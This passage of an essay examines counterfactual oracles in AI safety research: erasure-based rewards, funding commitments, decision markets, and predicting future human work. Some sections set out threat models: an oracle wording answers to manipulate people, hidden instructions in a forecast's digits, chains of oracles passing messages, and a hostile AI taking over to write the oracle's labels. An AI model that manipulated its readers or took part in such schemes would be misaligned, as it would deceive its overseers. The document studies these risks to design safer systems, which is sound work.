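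Wei Dai entered two general schemes for warnings in the contest. In the first, which he called "Plagiarize the future", the oracle predicts the articles that a newspaper or other publication will run, and people read them to find disasters they can still prevent. The second asks the oracle to predict crimes and automatically compares its answer with a database of crimes that occurred. Police who read the answer could watch the places it names, but they would have poor grounds for arresting anyone, since the people named commit those crimes only if no one reads the answer. Because the database holds only recorded crimes, the oracle would learn to predict what the police record.

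Low-bandwidth oracles can also give warnings. In an entry called "Evacuation!", the oracle chooses which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster and is rewarded according to the costs and benefits of the actual evacuation. This works for an earthquake, because people can see which houses fell. It works less well when the precaution itself prevents the harm, because the judges then have to guess what would have happened without it. With a counterfactual oracle, the marker can directly observe the outcome after an erasure, when nobody has taken the precaution on the oracle's advice.

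### Disasters that stop the marker

Dai pointed out that under both of his schemes, an oracle can't predict a disaster severe enough to disable the oracle or its marker, because such a prediction never earns a reward. People who read its forecasts might therefore feel safe when they aren't.

Suppose that next month there is a 10% chance of a flood that leaves the marker working and a 5% chance of an earthquake that destroys it, and that the two cannot both happen. The marker rewards the oracle only in the 95% of cases without the earthquake, so the oracle gets the most reward on average by answering as if those were the only cases. It puts the earthquake at 0% and the flood at 10/95, or about 10.5%. The flood forecast is nearly right, but the earthquake forecast misses a 5% risk.

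In the replies under *Contest*, one participant suggested giving the reward in advance. If people fear an attack on the oracle, the marker immediately gives it the reward it would receive if the attack were certain. If the period ends quietly and the marker still works, it replaces this with the reward for a quiet period. If the attack destroys the marker, the oracle keeps the advance reward, which is the correct one. Dai thought this might work if designers could make the oracle care directly about its reward. A trained oracle would still learn nothing about successful attacks, because developers can't train an oracle that an attack has destroyed.

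Dai then noticed that the oracle can still predict failed attacks, and people could use those predictions as a warning. But the warning is hard to interpret. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening and a 50% chance of succeeding, the oracle puts the chance of a failed attack at 5/95, or 5.3%. It would also predict 5.3% if an attack had a 53% chance of happening and a 95% chance of succeeding. The chance of losing the oracle is 5% in the first case and 50% in the second.

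Another suggestion in the same exchange gets around this by having the oracle predict something harmless. After an erasure, the operators choose at random how much to spend on defence that week, and the oracle predicts their choice. Say they choose weak or strong defence with equal chances, and an attack is coming that the marker would survive half the time behind a weak defence and 95% of the time behind a strong one. The marker can pay only if it survives, so the oracle puts the chance of a strong defence at

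0.475 / (0.475 + 0.25) ≈ 66%

If no attack were coming, the oracle would answer 50%. The operators can tell from the difference that strong defence matters this week, without any record of a successful attack. The oracle needs a good model of attackers to work this out, because it would see very few weeks in which the defence made a difference.

### Choosing among a million projects

A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the answer doesn't help someone choose between untried options. Armstrong's solution is a commitment, a promise about what the users will do after an erasure. In his example, a funder is choosing among a million research projects on AI safety.

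The funder first publishes the list and promises, as in the earlier example, that if the answer is erased, it will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them. The oracle then names the team it expects to beat other teams most consistently. Normally the funder reads the name and funds that team. After an erasure nobody sees the name, and the marker receives the funder's verdict on the two random teams.

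The commitment removes much of the gap because the funder judges teams that received money. The oracle therefore predicts how a project performs when funded, which is what the reader needs to know. Being the oracle's choice can still affect the results, since a team that knows an oracle picked it might work harder or attract money from other funders. This would make a forecast of the team's exact results less accurate, but it wouldn't make the choice worse unless being picked would have helped a different team more.

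The trouble is that the funder almost never tries any particular project. An erasure happens with probability ε, and the lot then picks two of a million projects, so the chance that the funder tries a given project is

ε · 2/1,000,000

At ε = 1%, this is one in 50 million for each question. If the oracle only names a team and gets a mark when that team is one of the two drawn, its chance of a mark is one in 500,000 even when the answer is erased. An ideal agent would still name the best team, because any positive chance is enough, but a trained oracle would learn nothing from marks this rare.

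The funder can get more out of an erasure by asking for a rating r of every project, where the chance that project i beats project j is

r_i / (r_i + r_j)

A project rated 9 then has a 90% chance of beating one rated 1. The marker can score the oracle's forecast for whichever two projects are picked by lot, so each erasure gives one label. Funding 20 random teams would cost ten times as much and give 190 pairs, but these would carry less information than 190 separate pairs because they would share teams.

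Even so, 400 erasures with two teams each would test at most 800 projects, or 0.08% of the list. The oracle has to work out from the descriptions of those 800 what makes a project succeed and apply this to the 999,200 untried ones. Past grants can supply more examples, but reviewers chose those projects because they looked promising, so the record contains few that looked unpromising.

Random testing also mostly checks the oracle's ratings of ordinary projects, while the funder pays only for the project with the highest rating. Among 800 random projects, the expected number from the best thousand is 0.8. Christiano's guarantee covers the ratings of the projects that could be drawn, taken as a whole, so an oracle could rate nearly all of them well and still give the highest rating to a project whose description happens to exploit a flaw in the oracle's judgement. Funders could reduce this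 risk by asking the oracle for a shortlist of, say, 50 and drawing the two test projects from it. They would have to fix the shortlist in an earlier episode, so that the oracle that rates the projects doesn't also choose which ones to test.

### Trials and markets that choose at random

A randomized trial uses the same principle. Doctors assign patients to treatments at random, so the choice of treatment doesn't depend on how ill someone is. A trial usually tests a few options on many people, whereas under its commitment the funder tests many options once each and relies on the oracle to connect the results. In Armstrong's low-bandwidth version, which lies between the two, the oracle names a team, the funder pays that team and a random one, and the oracle's reward depends on whether its team does better. The table compares the three for 100 funding decisions.

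| Method | Teams funded on the oracle's advice | Teams funded by lot | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs every time | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactual oracle, ε = 1% | 99 | 2 | 1 |

The counterfactual oracle wastes the least money and gives the fewest labels. The same is true for the medical treatments that Armstrong and O'Rourke mention. If a trial follows each erasure, users get predicted results for about 99 treatments for each trial they pay for. Those predictions could help a company decide which treatments to test first. A regulator would be right to keep asking for the trials.

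People who design prediction markets have faced the same problem for decades. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what will follow from each possible decision, and the organisers cancel the bets on decisions that nobody takes. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains why this spoils the incentives. Nobody can observe the consequences of an action that wasn't taken, so no proper scoring rule can score forecasts about it.

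The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such markets show which outcomes go together with a decision, which can differ from what the decision causes. In one of Dynomight's thought experiments, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A day before the betting closes, the organisers reveal which kind of coin B is. They then flip whichever coin has the higher price. Early bettors know that the organisers will flip B only if it always lands heads, so a bet on B is worth far more than 59 cents. When someone ran this experiment, people bid B well above A, though the prices were right by the time the market closed.

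In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson himself accepts that the early prices were biased. He blames the order of events, since people set prices, then learn something new, then decide. He argues that the bias disappears if the decision immediately follows the prices, and notes that prices conditional on a random decision also avoid it. Armstrong's commitment uses this second remedy. If users promised that after an erasure they would look at what B was and then choose a coin, an oracle would forecast nearly 100% heads for B. If they promise to choose at random instead, it forecasts 59% for B and 60% for A, and the reader picks the right coin.

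How often to randomize depends on how much harm the random decisions might do. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide. Traders would then look only at prices conditional on that roll, which comes up once in 36. For everyday use, he suggests a less harmful method, randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals the market would otherwise have accepted, because missing a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This gives good estimates of what happens without the change, but the estimates for accepted proposals may still be biased. A reader asked whether the bets should also depend on the decision having been random. The counterfactual oracle's reward does depend on this, so it is closer to the dice version.

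*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) treats the randomization more generally. The organisers use the forecasts to give every action some probability of being chosen, and they never let this probability fall to zero. If they divide a forecaster's score for an action by the action's probability φ, the forecaster expects

φ · (score / φ) = score

for each action, as if every action had its own market that always paid out. With a million projects, two of which the lot picks, the organisers would have to multiply the scores by 500,000. That would bankrupt a market that pays in money. An oracle's reward is only a number, so its designers can make it as large as they like, although such rare and enormous rewards would make training very unstable.

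Organisers who randomize must sometimes take an action that looks worse in the forecasts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* tries to avoid this by scoring forecasters on an observable stand-in for each action's consequences, such as information from other forecasters. The organisers can then always take the action that looks best. An oracle scored this way would need no commitments, but it would be predicting the stand-in, and its users would have to be sure that the stand-in reliably reflected how good a project was.

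Markets have another weakness here that an oracle might not share. A contractor could bid up the price of its own proposal to win the work, and if bets count only in the one case in 100 that the organisers decide at random, it would rarely lose the money. An oracle that only maximises its reward has no reason to favour any project.

### Whether the users would keep their promise

When an answer is erased, the funder gets no answer and must still pay for two randomly chosen projects, which will probably be mediocre. Many funders would be tempted to skip the test or to spend the money on projects they liked better. If the oracle predicts this, the effect on its answers depends on how funders break their promise.

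Skipping tests at random does little harm. If users run the promised test with probability k, regardless of the projects and circumstances, and the marker gives zero when there is no result, the expected reward shrinks by the factor k, just as it does with ε, and the best answer stays the same. A trained oracle gets fewer labels, so at k = 50% it needs twice as many questions to get the same number. If the oracle is certain that users will never run the test, every answer earns zero, and it has no reason to prefer a good project to a bad one.

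Skipping tests selectively distorts the answers. Imagine a project that succeeds half the time in good economic years and 20% of the time in bad ones, and that both kinds of year are equally likely. Its true chance is 35%. Suppose the users can usually afford to run the test in good years and do so 80% of the time, but only 20% of the time in bad years. The oracle gets its reward only when they run it, so its best answer is

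(0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 44%

The oracle overrates every project that does well when money is plentiful. If the users replace the random projects with their favourites, they bring back the problem of the two coins, because the oracle then learns how projects do when people already have a reason to believe in them.

Forecasters in a decision market need a similar assurance. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets*, they don't have to know the organisers' rule for choosing an action, as long as they trust that it gives every action some chance of being chosen. An oracle's users can earn that trust in several ways.

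The simplest approach is to ask questions that are cheap to test. For example, a charity could ask how many people would reply to a particular letter, and commit to sending that letter if the answer is erased. The test would cost a few stamps, and the charity would probably have sent the letter anyway.

For more expensive tests, the replies under *Contest* mention "erasure insurance". If two projects cost 500,000 dollars and ε is 1%, insurance against an erasure costs about 5,000 dollars per question plus the insurer's margin. The test is then funded in bad years as well as good ones. The policy should pay the two teams directly, since users who received the money themselves could spend it on something else.

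The third way is to run the experiments before asking the oracle. In one entry for the low-bandwidth oracle, the oracle ranks a million experiments by how much people would learn from each. A program picks three at random, the users run them, and a panel of experts ranks the three before seeing the oracle's ranking. The oracle earns its reward only if the two rankings agree. The entrant pointed out that the users could run the three experiments before switching the oracle on, which would matter if the oracle doubted that they would run them afterwards. The users would have to hide the results from the oracle and run three experiments for each question.

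The design of a counterfactual oracle could combine this with a draw made in advance. Everitt and colleagues' version already makes the draw when the question arrives. The funder could make it a year earlier, run the test only if the draw comes up as an erasure, and ask the oracle the question at the end of the year. By then the funder has either run the test as promised or had no need to run it. But it would have to wait a year for every answer and make sure that nothing the oracle knows reveals which teams got money.

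### Turning a low-bandwidth oracle into a counterfactual one

Another entry generalizes the funding example to any question for a low-bandwidth oracle with a list L of allowed answers and a reward R(l) for each answer l. After an erasure, the users pick an answer l from the list at random, act on it as if the oracle had given it, and then work out R(l). If the oracle's hidden answer o was the same as l, the oracle receives R(l). Otherwise, in the entry as posted, it receives minus infinity.

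That last detail can't be right. Every answer has some chance of differing from the random one, so every answer has an expected reward of minus infinity, and the oracle has no reason to prefer any of them. Any finite constant c works instead. If the list has n answers, the expected reward for o is

ε · (R(o)/n + c · (n − 1)/n)

where R(o) now stands for the average reward when the users act on o. The second term is the same for every o, so the best answer is the one with the highest average reward.

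The converted oracle's advantage is that its users hardly ever have to work out a reward, though the entrant doesn't claim that it is safer than the original. An ordinary low-bandwidth oracle needs a score for every answer, which can take a year each time. The converted one needs a score only after an erasure, so the users can read one answer and immediately ask the next question. In the entry's example, users who are designing a faster computer processor ask one oracle after another for advice, and each oracle chooses its answer from a short list. If an erasure occurs, the users stop, build a processor with the advice they have so far and score its performance.

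With 16 allowed answers, each reply carries 4 bits of information, so 20 replies carry 80 bits, enough for fairly detailed advice. At ε = 1%, there is about an 82% chance that none of the 20 replies is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against running ordinary low-bandwidth oracles in this way before the first oracle's reward is settled, because each could supply half of a dangerous message and collect its reward once people had released both oracles. In the converted design, each oracle's reward is final before anyone reads its answer, so an oracle that cares only about its own episode gains nothing by contributing to such a message.

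Slow learning is again the weak point, because the oracle gets an informative mark only if an erasure occurs and the random answer matches its own. With 16 answers and ε = 1%, this happens about once in 1,600 questions. If the oracle instead predicts a reward for every answer on the list, as with the project ratings, it gets an informative mark about once in 100 questions.

### Asking, acting and asking again

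In the entry "Debate prep", a political candidate has the oracle predict an upcoming debate, as a transcript or video, and uses the prediction to prepare. Her team then asks for another prediction of the same debate. They repeat this until the predictions consistently show her winning or an erasure occurs.

The candidate can ask again because she read the earlier answers, and Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again only after an erasure. Each prediction describes the debate that would take place if she had studied all the earlier predictions and then stopped. Suppose the first prediction is that she loses by 10 points in the polls taken afterwards. She prepares better answers, and the second prediction is that she loses by 4, so using the first would change the result by 6 points. The third is that she loses by 1, and the fourth is that she wins by 1. She then has no reason to change anything,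 so she follows her plan and the fourth prediction should hold, unless the opponent finds out about it.

More generally, write m_k for the outcome when people have read and acted on k answers. Answer number k + 1 forecasts m_k, and once people have acted on it the outcome is m_(k+1). The gap for that answer is

m_(k+1) − m_k

which covers only the effect of the latest answer. For the company with an unread profit of 6, the forecasts follow the series of corrections worked out earlier, so the gap shrinks from 1.8 towards zero as they approach the self-confirming profit of 10.5. So repeated asking can lead to a self-confirming prediction after all. The difference from an ordinary oracle is that no oracle along the way earns anything by steering towards it, and users who don't like where the forecasts are heading can stop.

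Planners can use the same method for warnings. After reading that the chance of a flood is 30%, the town builds its barrier and asks again. The barrier now exists whether or not anyone reads the second answer, so the oracle accounts for it and predicts a 3% chance. The town then knows both its original risk and the risk that remains.

Asking repeatedly has drawbacks. Ten rounds at ε = 1% have about a 10% chance of ending in an erasure, after which the candidate must debate with the preparation she already has. Her team will be very tempted to break the rule and ask once more, and if the oracle predicts that, its predictions will already include the extra help. Each debate also provides at most one label, however many times the team asks, so ten rounds before each debate would yield about one label every ten debates. A predicted transcript in which she wins may only be the most likely of many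 possible debates, so the team should also ask for the probability that she wins, which a program can score far more reliably than a transcript.

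## Predicting the work people would have done

A predicted debate is useful mainly for what the speakers say in it. The candidate can borrow a good reply from the transcript even if nobody asks her that question. Dai's winning entries in Armstrong's contest apply the same idea to work of all kinds. The users ask the oracle to predict a text that people will write if nobody sees its answer, such as the best research posts of the coming month. In most episodes they then read the predicted text without waiting for anyone to write it.

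Asking the oracle to predict human work also lets us score answers to some questions we otherwise couldn't. If a committee writes its best plan for a company by Friday, a program can compare that plan with the oracle's prediction. It matters less, too, that reading a prediction can change what happens. Once people have read a predicted article, its author has little reason to write it, so the prediction turns out false, but the article's arguments are just as good.

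### Forum posts, committees and a message from next week

In Dai's first entry, the oracle predicts the posts that will get the most votes over some period on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. If the oracle's answer is erased, people write and vote as usual, and a machine-learning model then compares the oracle's posts with the real winners. Dai expected this to speed up safety research considerably, and he thought it safe because readers would see only posts like those they would have written themselves. If the oracle might fool the comparing model, he would use a cruder measure of similarity instead. "Plagiarize the future" extends the idea to any publication, and Dai suggested using it for warnings, to advance other fields of research, or to make money.

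In "Superintelligent Agents", another of Dai's entries, the oracle predicts what a committee would recommend doing next, and the users then do it. The committee may recommend further questions to the oracle, which makes the arrangement much more powerful. It could first ask what would happen after each of several actions, then ask what it would recommend if it knew all the predicted consequences. If one of the first answers is erased, people carry out that action and the committee scores the consequences to produce the label. Dai compares the result to a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score. With 20 candidate actions and ε = 1%, people have an 18% chance of having to carry out at least one of them as a test, so the committee can only list actions whose consequences it would accept.

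The contestant cousin_it proposed that users promise to wait a week after an erasure and then write the most useful message they can to themselves a week earlier. The oracle predicts that message, which could contain scientific papers, the locations of disasters or winning lottery numbers. cousin_it joked that without a size limit it could contain the whole internet.

Next week's lottery numbers are a poor example because the oracle only guesses what people will write and gets no information from the future. Six numbers from 49 can be drawn in nearly 14 million ways, and if the draw is fair, the oracle can't predict them any better than anyone else. It would probably fill in some numbers anyway, because a message with numbers looks more like the real one, and wrong numbers would barely lower its score if the scoring compares whole texts.

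Christiano had earlier suggested predicting a person's judgement instead of an article. His examples in Arbital include machines that trade assets or operate heavy equipment. Whenever such a machine needs guidance, it predicts what a person would say and acts on the prediction. In the rare cases picked by the biased coin, a person also gives a verdict, perhaps long after the machine has acted. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that this is a counterfactual oracle that imitates a person and helps to oversee a larger system. *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a research grant to Christiano, presents it as a middle way between leaving machines alone and having a person approve every decision.

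The person can take hours over a decision the machine made in seconds, so a good prediction of their verdict may be wiser than a real-time overseer's. The overseer can also be a group, and Christiano mentions a whole democracy as an extreme case. He argues that any failure then comes either from a bad prediction or from a mistake that human overseers would have made too.

### A month's work in a day

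Suppose a research group asks each morning what it would write over the next 30 days if nobody saw the answer, and spends the day reading the result. The next morning it asks again, and the new answer builds on what the group has just read. After an erasure, the group does the 30 days' work itself and asks nothing more until it has finished. There are 1/ε questions for each erasure on average, so the group gets

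1/ε months of work in 1/ε + 30 days

| Erasure rate | Months of work per erasure | Days they take | Speed-up | Erasures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 32 | 1.9 times | 11 |
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 7.5 times | 9 |
| 1% | 100 | 130 | 23 times | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,030 | 29 times | 1 in about 3 years |

These figures assume a perfect oracle and readers who can absorb a month of research in a day. The speed-up can't exceed 30, because reading still takes a day, so lowering the erasure rate below 1% adds little speed and gives up most of the labels. At 10% the group works more than seven times as fast as usual and still gets nine labels a year. That is far too few to train an oracle from scratch, so it would have to learn from old texts first or serve many groups.

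### How good the text can be

An oracle that predicts a committee's plan will include the committee's mistakes, however clever the oracle is. Dai relied on this for safety, since the readers see nothing stranger than their own future work, but it also limits the plan's quality. Users can raise that limit by promising more time or better people, because requesting a prediction of a year's work by twenty experts takes no longer than requesting a prediction of one person's afternoon. If the answer is erased, however, the twenty experts have to do the year's work.

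The text can also fall short of what the people would have written. In a favourable case reported by Ajith and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent was given six earlier papers and a searchable archive that ended on 30 September 2024, and had to predict the paper that built on those six. That paper appeared a year later and described a way to detect unanswerable questions from a language model's internal activity. The agent's abstract proposed nearly the same method and scored 9 out of 10 for similarity, compared with an average of 5.86 for such agents. The task would be harder for an oracle, because nobody could tell it which earlier papers an unwritten one would build on.

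The agent's abstract also reported causal evidence from experiments that nobody had run. The real paper happened to report something similar, but a reader in 2024 couldn't have known that. Readers can check a predicted proof or argument for themselves, but a predicted experiment shows only what the oracle expects researchers to report. For the group in the table, the hundredth month of research would build on 99 months of results, most of them only predicted. Predicted empirical articles are therefore more useful as suggestions about what to test than as findings.

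Dai worries that an oracle that can't predict a person exactly might approximate them with something human-like whose values aren't human, and that the resulting advice could be dangerous. Christiano is less concerned, arguing that a weak predictor will make errors of judgement but that its failures won't come from having different goals from its overseer. His view seems right for verdicts on a purchase or a machine's next move, where one bad prediction does limited harm. Dai's concern looks more serious for long plans that people carry out, because a consistent error in predicting what people care about would have much the same effect as different values.

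### What people still have to do

Forum posts take little extra work to use as labels because people write them anyway. If a special committee of five people instead works for a week after each erasure, that takes 200 hours, or an average of two hours per question at ε = 1%. In every case the marker has to score a long text by its similarity to another, which can reward a vague blend of possible texts over an exact prediction.

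The method also depends on people doing the work properly. In cousin_it's design, the users who write the message know that their past selves will never receive it. They have spent a week without the oracle's help, and writing a careful message is extra work that benefits only the users in other episodes. If they would scribble two lines, the oracle will predict two lines, and its readers will get only those. Forum authors don't have this problem, since they write for real readers.

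People who rarely do the work may also lose the skill to do it. At an erasure rate of 0.1%, the research group would do a month of its own research about once every three years. Christiano thinks this is a weak constraint for his overseers, because one person can oversee thousands of machines and so still review a few decisions each day or month. The research group has too few cases for that, which is another reason for it to choose a higher rate.

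### Letting the person ask the oracle for help

Hubinger's contest entry tries to raise the cap on quality without more human labour. After an erasure, a person answers the question, but they may put any other question to the oracle while they work. Write M(Q) for the oracle's answer to question Q, H(Q|M) for the person's answer with this help, and d for a measure of the difference between two texts. After an erasure the oracle loses

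d(H(Q|M), M(Q))

points. Each subquestion has its own draw, so the person can usually read the oracle's answer to it. When a subquestion is erased too, another person answers it in the same way.

Suppose each person works for an hour and asks six subquestions. The answer to each subquestion predicts what someone would write after an hour with six subquestions of their own, and so on. Counting three levels of subquestions, the answer to the main question represents 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 hours of work. Yet the expected labour after an erasure is only 1/(1 − 6ε) hours, which is about 1.06 hours at ε = 1% and 2.5 hours at 10%. Christiano had already proposed building strong answers from many small human contributions like this, in a scheme called iterated distillation and amplification.

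Dai objected that people now read some of the oracle's answers during an erasure. Those answers influence the person whose text becomes the label, so an oracle that cared about its score on the main question could word them to make that person easier to predict. Another commenter described the extreme case, in which every answer is an argument that persuades its reader to reply with the same argument, so every label would match the oracle's answer. These would be self-confirming predictions, which the design was meant to prevent.

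Christiano answered that an oracle which cares only about its score on the current question has no reason to improve its score on another, and that an oracle with wider concerns would be dangerous with or without subquestions. Dai still thought nesting was worse, because manipulation can then raise the score on a question that has already been set, whereas it mostly changes which question comes next when questions are asked one after another.

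Christiano then said that he didn't trust this kind of reasoning at all, and preferred his own test of which models training is likely to produce. Dai noticed that this objection counts against the whole contest, which asked entrants to reason from rewards. Armstrong gave Christiano $50 of the prize money for his critique.

Hubinger's first adjustment was to reward the oracle only if all the subquestions are erased as well, so that nobody reads any of its answers. If a main question and its subquestions make n questions in total, the chance of this is

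εⁿ

With ε = 0.1 and seven questions, the chance that all the answers are erased is one in ten million. Someone who asked 100 main questions a day would see this happen about once every 274 years. With ε = 0.01, the chance falls to one in 100 trillion. Adding a second level of subquestions would bring the total to 43 questions.

Dai pointed out that a complete erasure would be useless even if it happened. People would have to answer every subquestion, and the subquestions of those, by hand until they ran out of time, so the oracle would predict unfinished work. He thought it made more sense to ask what some people would write after thinking for a while on their own, as in his forum entry. Hubinger called this a good point.

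He had also suggested making erasures more likely further down the tree of questions. If the main question's answer is erased 10% of the time, and each of its six subquestions' answers is then erased 90% of the time, all seven answers are erased in about 5.3% of cases. But the person then reads fewer than one of the six answers on average, so the oracle mostly learns to predict unaided work. The reward could instead grow with the depth of the erasure, so that most of the expected reward comes from complete erasures. At ε = 0.1 this would take a reward about ten million times larger, given once in ten million questions, and a trained oracle could learn nothing from that.

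Hubinger's last idea was to take the loss on each erased question and subtract the average loss on the other erased questions in the same tree. If three answers miss by 2, 4 and 6 points, their losses become −3, 0 and 3. If the oracle's copies cooperated to halve every miss, the losses would become −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The total is zero both times, so the copies gain nothing as a group. But he recognized that the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so gradient descent adjusts the model exactly as it would without the subtraction. The subtraction could help only with an oracle that already pursues the stated objective, and for such an oracle Christiano's reply may be enough.

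### How a hostile author could reach the reader

The flaw that cousin_it won a prize for identifying threatens all predictions of human work, because some of the predicted text may not be written by people.

1. After an erasure, a hostile AI might gain power before the predicted period ends.
2. It could then write the text that serves as the label, or take over the marker.
3. It might care about what happens in the read world, and choose a text that leads readers there to build an AI like itself.
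4. The oracle foresees this, and since its reward depends on matching the label, it writes that text.
5. In the read world, people read the text now and act on it.

A hostile AI that would have appeared in a month could therefore appear today. This can happen even if the oracle has no hostile aims, and erasure doesn't prevent it, because the harm comes from an accurate prediction. Dai also lists an unfriendly government as a possible hostile author, and a case where the oracle comes to believe it is in a simulation whose operators will tamper with its labels.

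The reader's exposure to this danger depends on how the oracle chooses its text. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each month that a hostile AI takes over. If the oracle samples its answer from the distribution of texts that might be written, as a language model does, each predicted month carries a 0.1% risk of a hostile text. The research group that reads about 100 predicted months has roughly a 9.5% chance of encountering at least one. It would have run about the same risk by living through those 100 months, but here it runs that risk in 130 days.

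If the oracle instead gives the text that scores best on average, a similarity score offers some protection. Ordinary research posts resemble one another more than they resemble a hostile text, so a typical post scores better. An exact-match score would favor the hostile text. People might write any of a million different messages, none with a chance above one in a thousand, so a hostile AI with a 1% chance of being the author could make its message the most likely one by always writing the same thing. Even under similarity scoring, it could write an ordinary post and hide its instructions in details that would vary from one human author to another.

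Passing messages along makes things much worse. Under cousin_it's design, the users could end their week after an erasure by asking the oracle for a message from the week after that, and copy it into their own. If they always did this, the chance x that the predicted message is hostile would satisfy

x = h + (1 − h)(1 − ε)x

where h is the chance of a takeover in any one week. With h = 0.1% and ε = 1%, x is about 9%, or ninety times the risk of a single week. A chain that runs on average for 100 weeks lets through almost anything that goes wrong in that time.

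Armstrong found that even a plain number can carry a message. A hostile AI that controls the share price could promise to make an oracle's forecast come true if the forecast's last digits contain the right instructions, so the oracle would gain by including them. If another oracle's prediction period overlaps with the first one's, the resulting AI can make the same offer to the second oracle, and so on back in time. Armstrong first thought such a chain could only hasten a hostile AI that was coming anyway. He later added that cooperating oracles might create one directly.

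*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same argument about language models asked to predict texts from the future. The training data needn't contain any writing by a hostile superintelligence, as long as the model predicts that such an author is likely. The model needn't be very capable either. The paper compares it to a human safety researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do. It says nobody should take that researcher's advice, and that hundreds of such people could endanger humanity. The paper concludes that, without a remedy, predicting future research helps only in futures that would have gone well anyway.

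### Replies to the argument

Dai replied that the hostile AI must be willing to give something up in its own world for a gain in a world where the erasure didn't happen. Philosophers discuss this choice as "counterfactual mugging". Someone tosses a coin, which comes up tails, and asks you for a small sum. They say that on heads they would have given you a large sum if they had predicted that you would pay on tails. An agent that cares only about the world it is in refuses. But the hostile AI gives up very little, since it only has to write a message. The users make the same sacrifice when they write careful messages that nobody will receive, so it is hard to be confident that no AI would.

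Shortening the prediction period reduces the risk more directly, since a one-day period has about a thirtieth of the risk of a one-month period. Armstrong suggested giving oracles more freedom in what they write when they predict only minutes ahead, because a hostile AI would have to take over the world and reward the oracle in that time. Such short periods work better for predicting share prices than for predicting research, which takes people months to write.

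cousin_it first proposed that nobody use an oracle during another oracle's prediction period, to stop messages from passing along a chain. The whole world would have to agree to this rule, which protects only the past, and people would always be tempted to break it. The discussion then produced a simpler rule: after an erasure, people stop using oracles until the erased answer's period is over, and insurance compensates the customers who have to wait. In the example above, this lowers the risk from 9% back to 0.1%. It does not protect against a hostile AI that arises within the period itself.

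Another commenter asked what would happen if an AI wrote the forum posts to manipulate people. Dai suggested predicting a private forum inside a safety research team. A closed group keeps out the most likely manipulators today, which are automated accounts and outsiders who want to influence the predicted posts. But an AI that had taken over the world could presumably get into a private forum too.

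The users can also cancel the reward if a takeover seems imminent. The oracle would then write as if no takeover could happen, just as it ignored the earthquake in the earlier example. Ignoring such events is a flaw when the oracle is used for warnings, but here it protects the readers. The cancellation has to work before the hostile AI can stop it. Armstrong thought this might be easier than shutting down the hostile AI, because people would design the cancellation mechanism for an oracle they still control.

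One entrant wanted to limit how much any author can affect what people read. Suppose the users ask only whether a research direction has more than a 20% chance of paying off, and a hostile AI has a 1% chance of writing the verdict. If p is the chance according to honest authors and u is the chance that the hostile AI would say yes, the oracle's figure is

0.99p + 0.01u

A figure above 20% means that p is more than 19%, and a lower one means that p is at most about 20.2%. The hostile AI can change the answer only when p is between 19% and about 20.2%. Dai pointed out that restrictions of this kind would rule out all his own entries, since a whole article gives its author far more influence than a yes-or-no answer. Armstrong called the problem hard and found no clean solution. Cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that write long answers. Dai thought this too sweeping, and he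 seems right as long as the chance of a takeover within the period is small and the users don't pass messages along.

### What erasure adds to a language model

Language models already learn by predicting what people wrote, without any erasures. A model can't have influenced texts that people wrote before it existed, so those texts are safe labels, and there are far more of them than any group could produce after erasures. A language model can now write a draft in the style of a committee. Dai's entries require predicting good work that people haven't done yet, which is harder.

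Tests published in 2026 suggest that models can partly predict what researchers will work on next. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* compared models' ideas with papers from roughly the next four months, for 52 topics at twelve monthly cutoffs. At least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas matched a later paper 49% of the time when it worked from recent abstracts, and 76% of the time when it worked from a one-paragraph summary of recent work. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 95% with the summary. A separate check found that the Qwen2.5 models' ideas were broader than GPT-4.1's, though it couldn't show how much this helped. There were about 313 later papers to match on average, and a broad idea is more likely to match at least one of them, so the 95% probably overstates how much a reader would learn.

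Ajith and colleagues also let their models generate a whole year of papers. These were less diverse and less novel than the papers people published that year. A group that relied on predicted research would probably explore fewer directions than it would have on its own, even if each predicted paper looked reasonable.

Choosing which predicted ideas to pursue is a separate task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to judge which of two ideas would do better, using results from public leaderboards. The trained models matched or beat larger ones. They could help a group pick from a long list of predicted posts, but the researchers haven't yet measured how well that works, and their study covered only language processing.

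Erasure still provides fresh labels that the model hasn't influenced, which training on existing text doesn't. People now draft posts and reports with language models, so new text partly reflects what models wrote, and a model trained on it can come to predict its own influence. After an erasure, the people who write the label haven't seen this model's answer. They may have used another model, though, so a group that wants human work as its label has to ask its writers to work without language models.

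Counterfactual oracles can also provide a fair test of how well a model imitates particular people. Christiano proposed recording the circumstances of a decision and checking whether an AI or a person is better at predicting what long deliberation would conclude. A ministry that has a model draft 1,000 briefings a year could do this by choosing 50 at random after the model has written them and having its staff write their own versions without seeing the drafts. The staff would do 5% of their old workload. By Christiano's guarantee, the 50 are representative of the other 950, apart from chance. If the model's drafts differ from the staff's mainly in wording, the ministry can rely on the rest with some confidence. If they recommend different policies, somebody has to find out which recommendations are better, because a model may outperform the people it imitates.

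## Imagining the erasure instead of carrying it out

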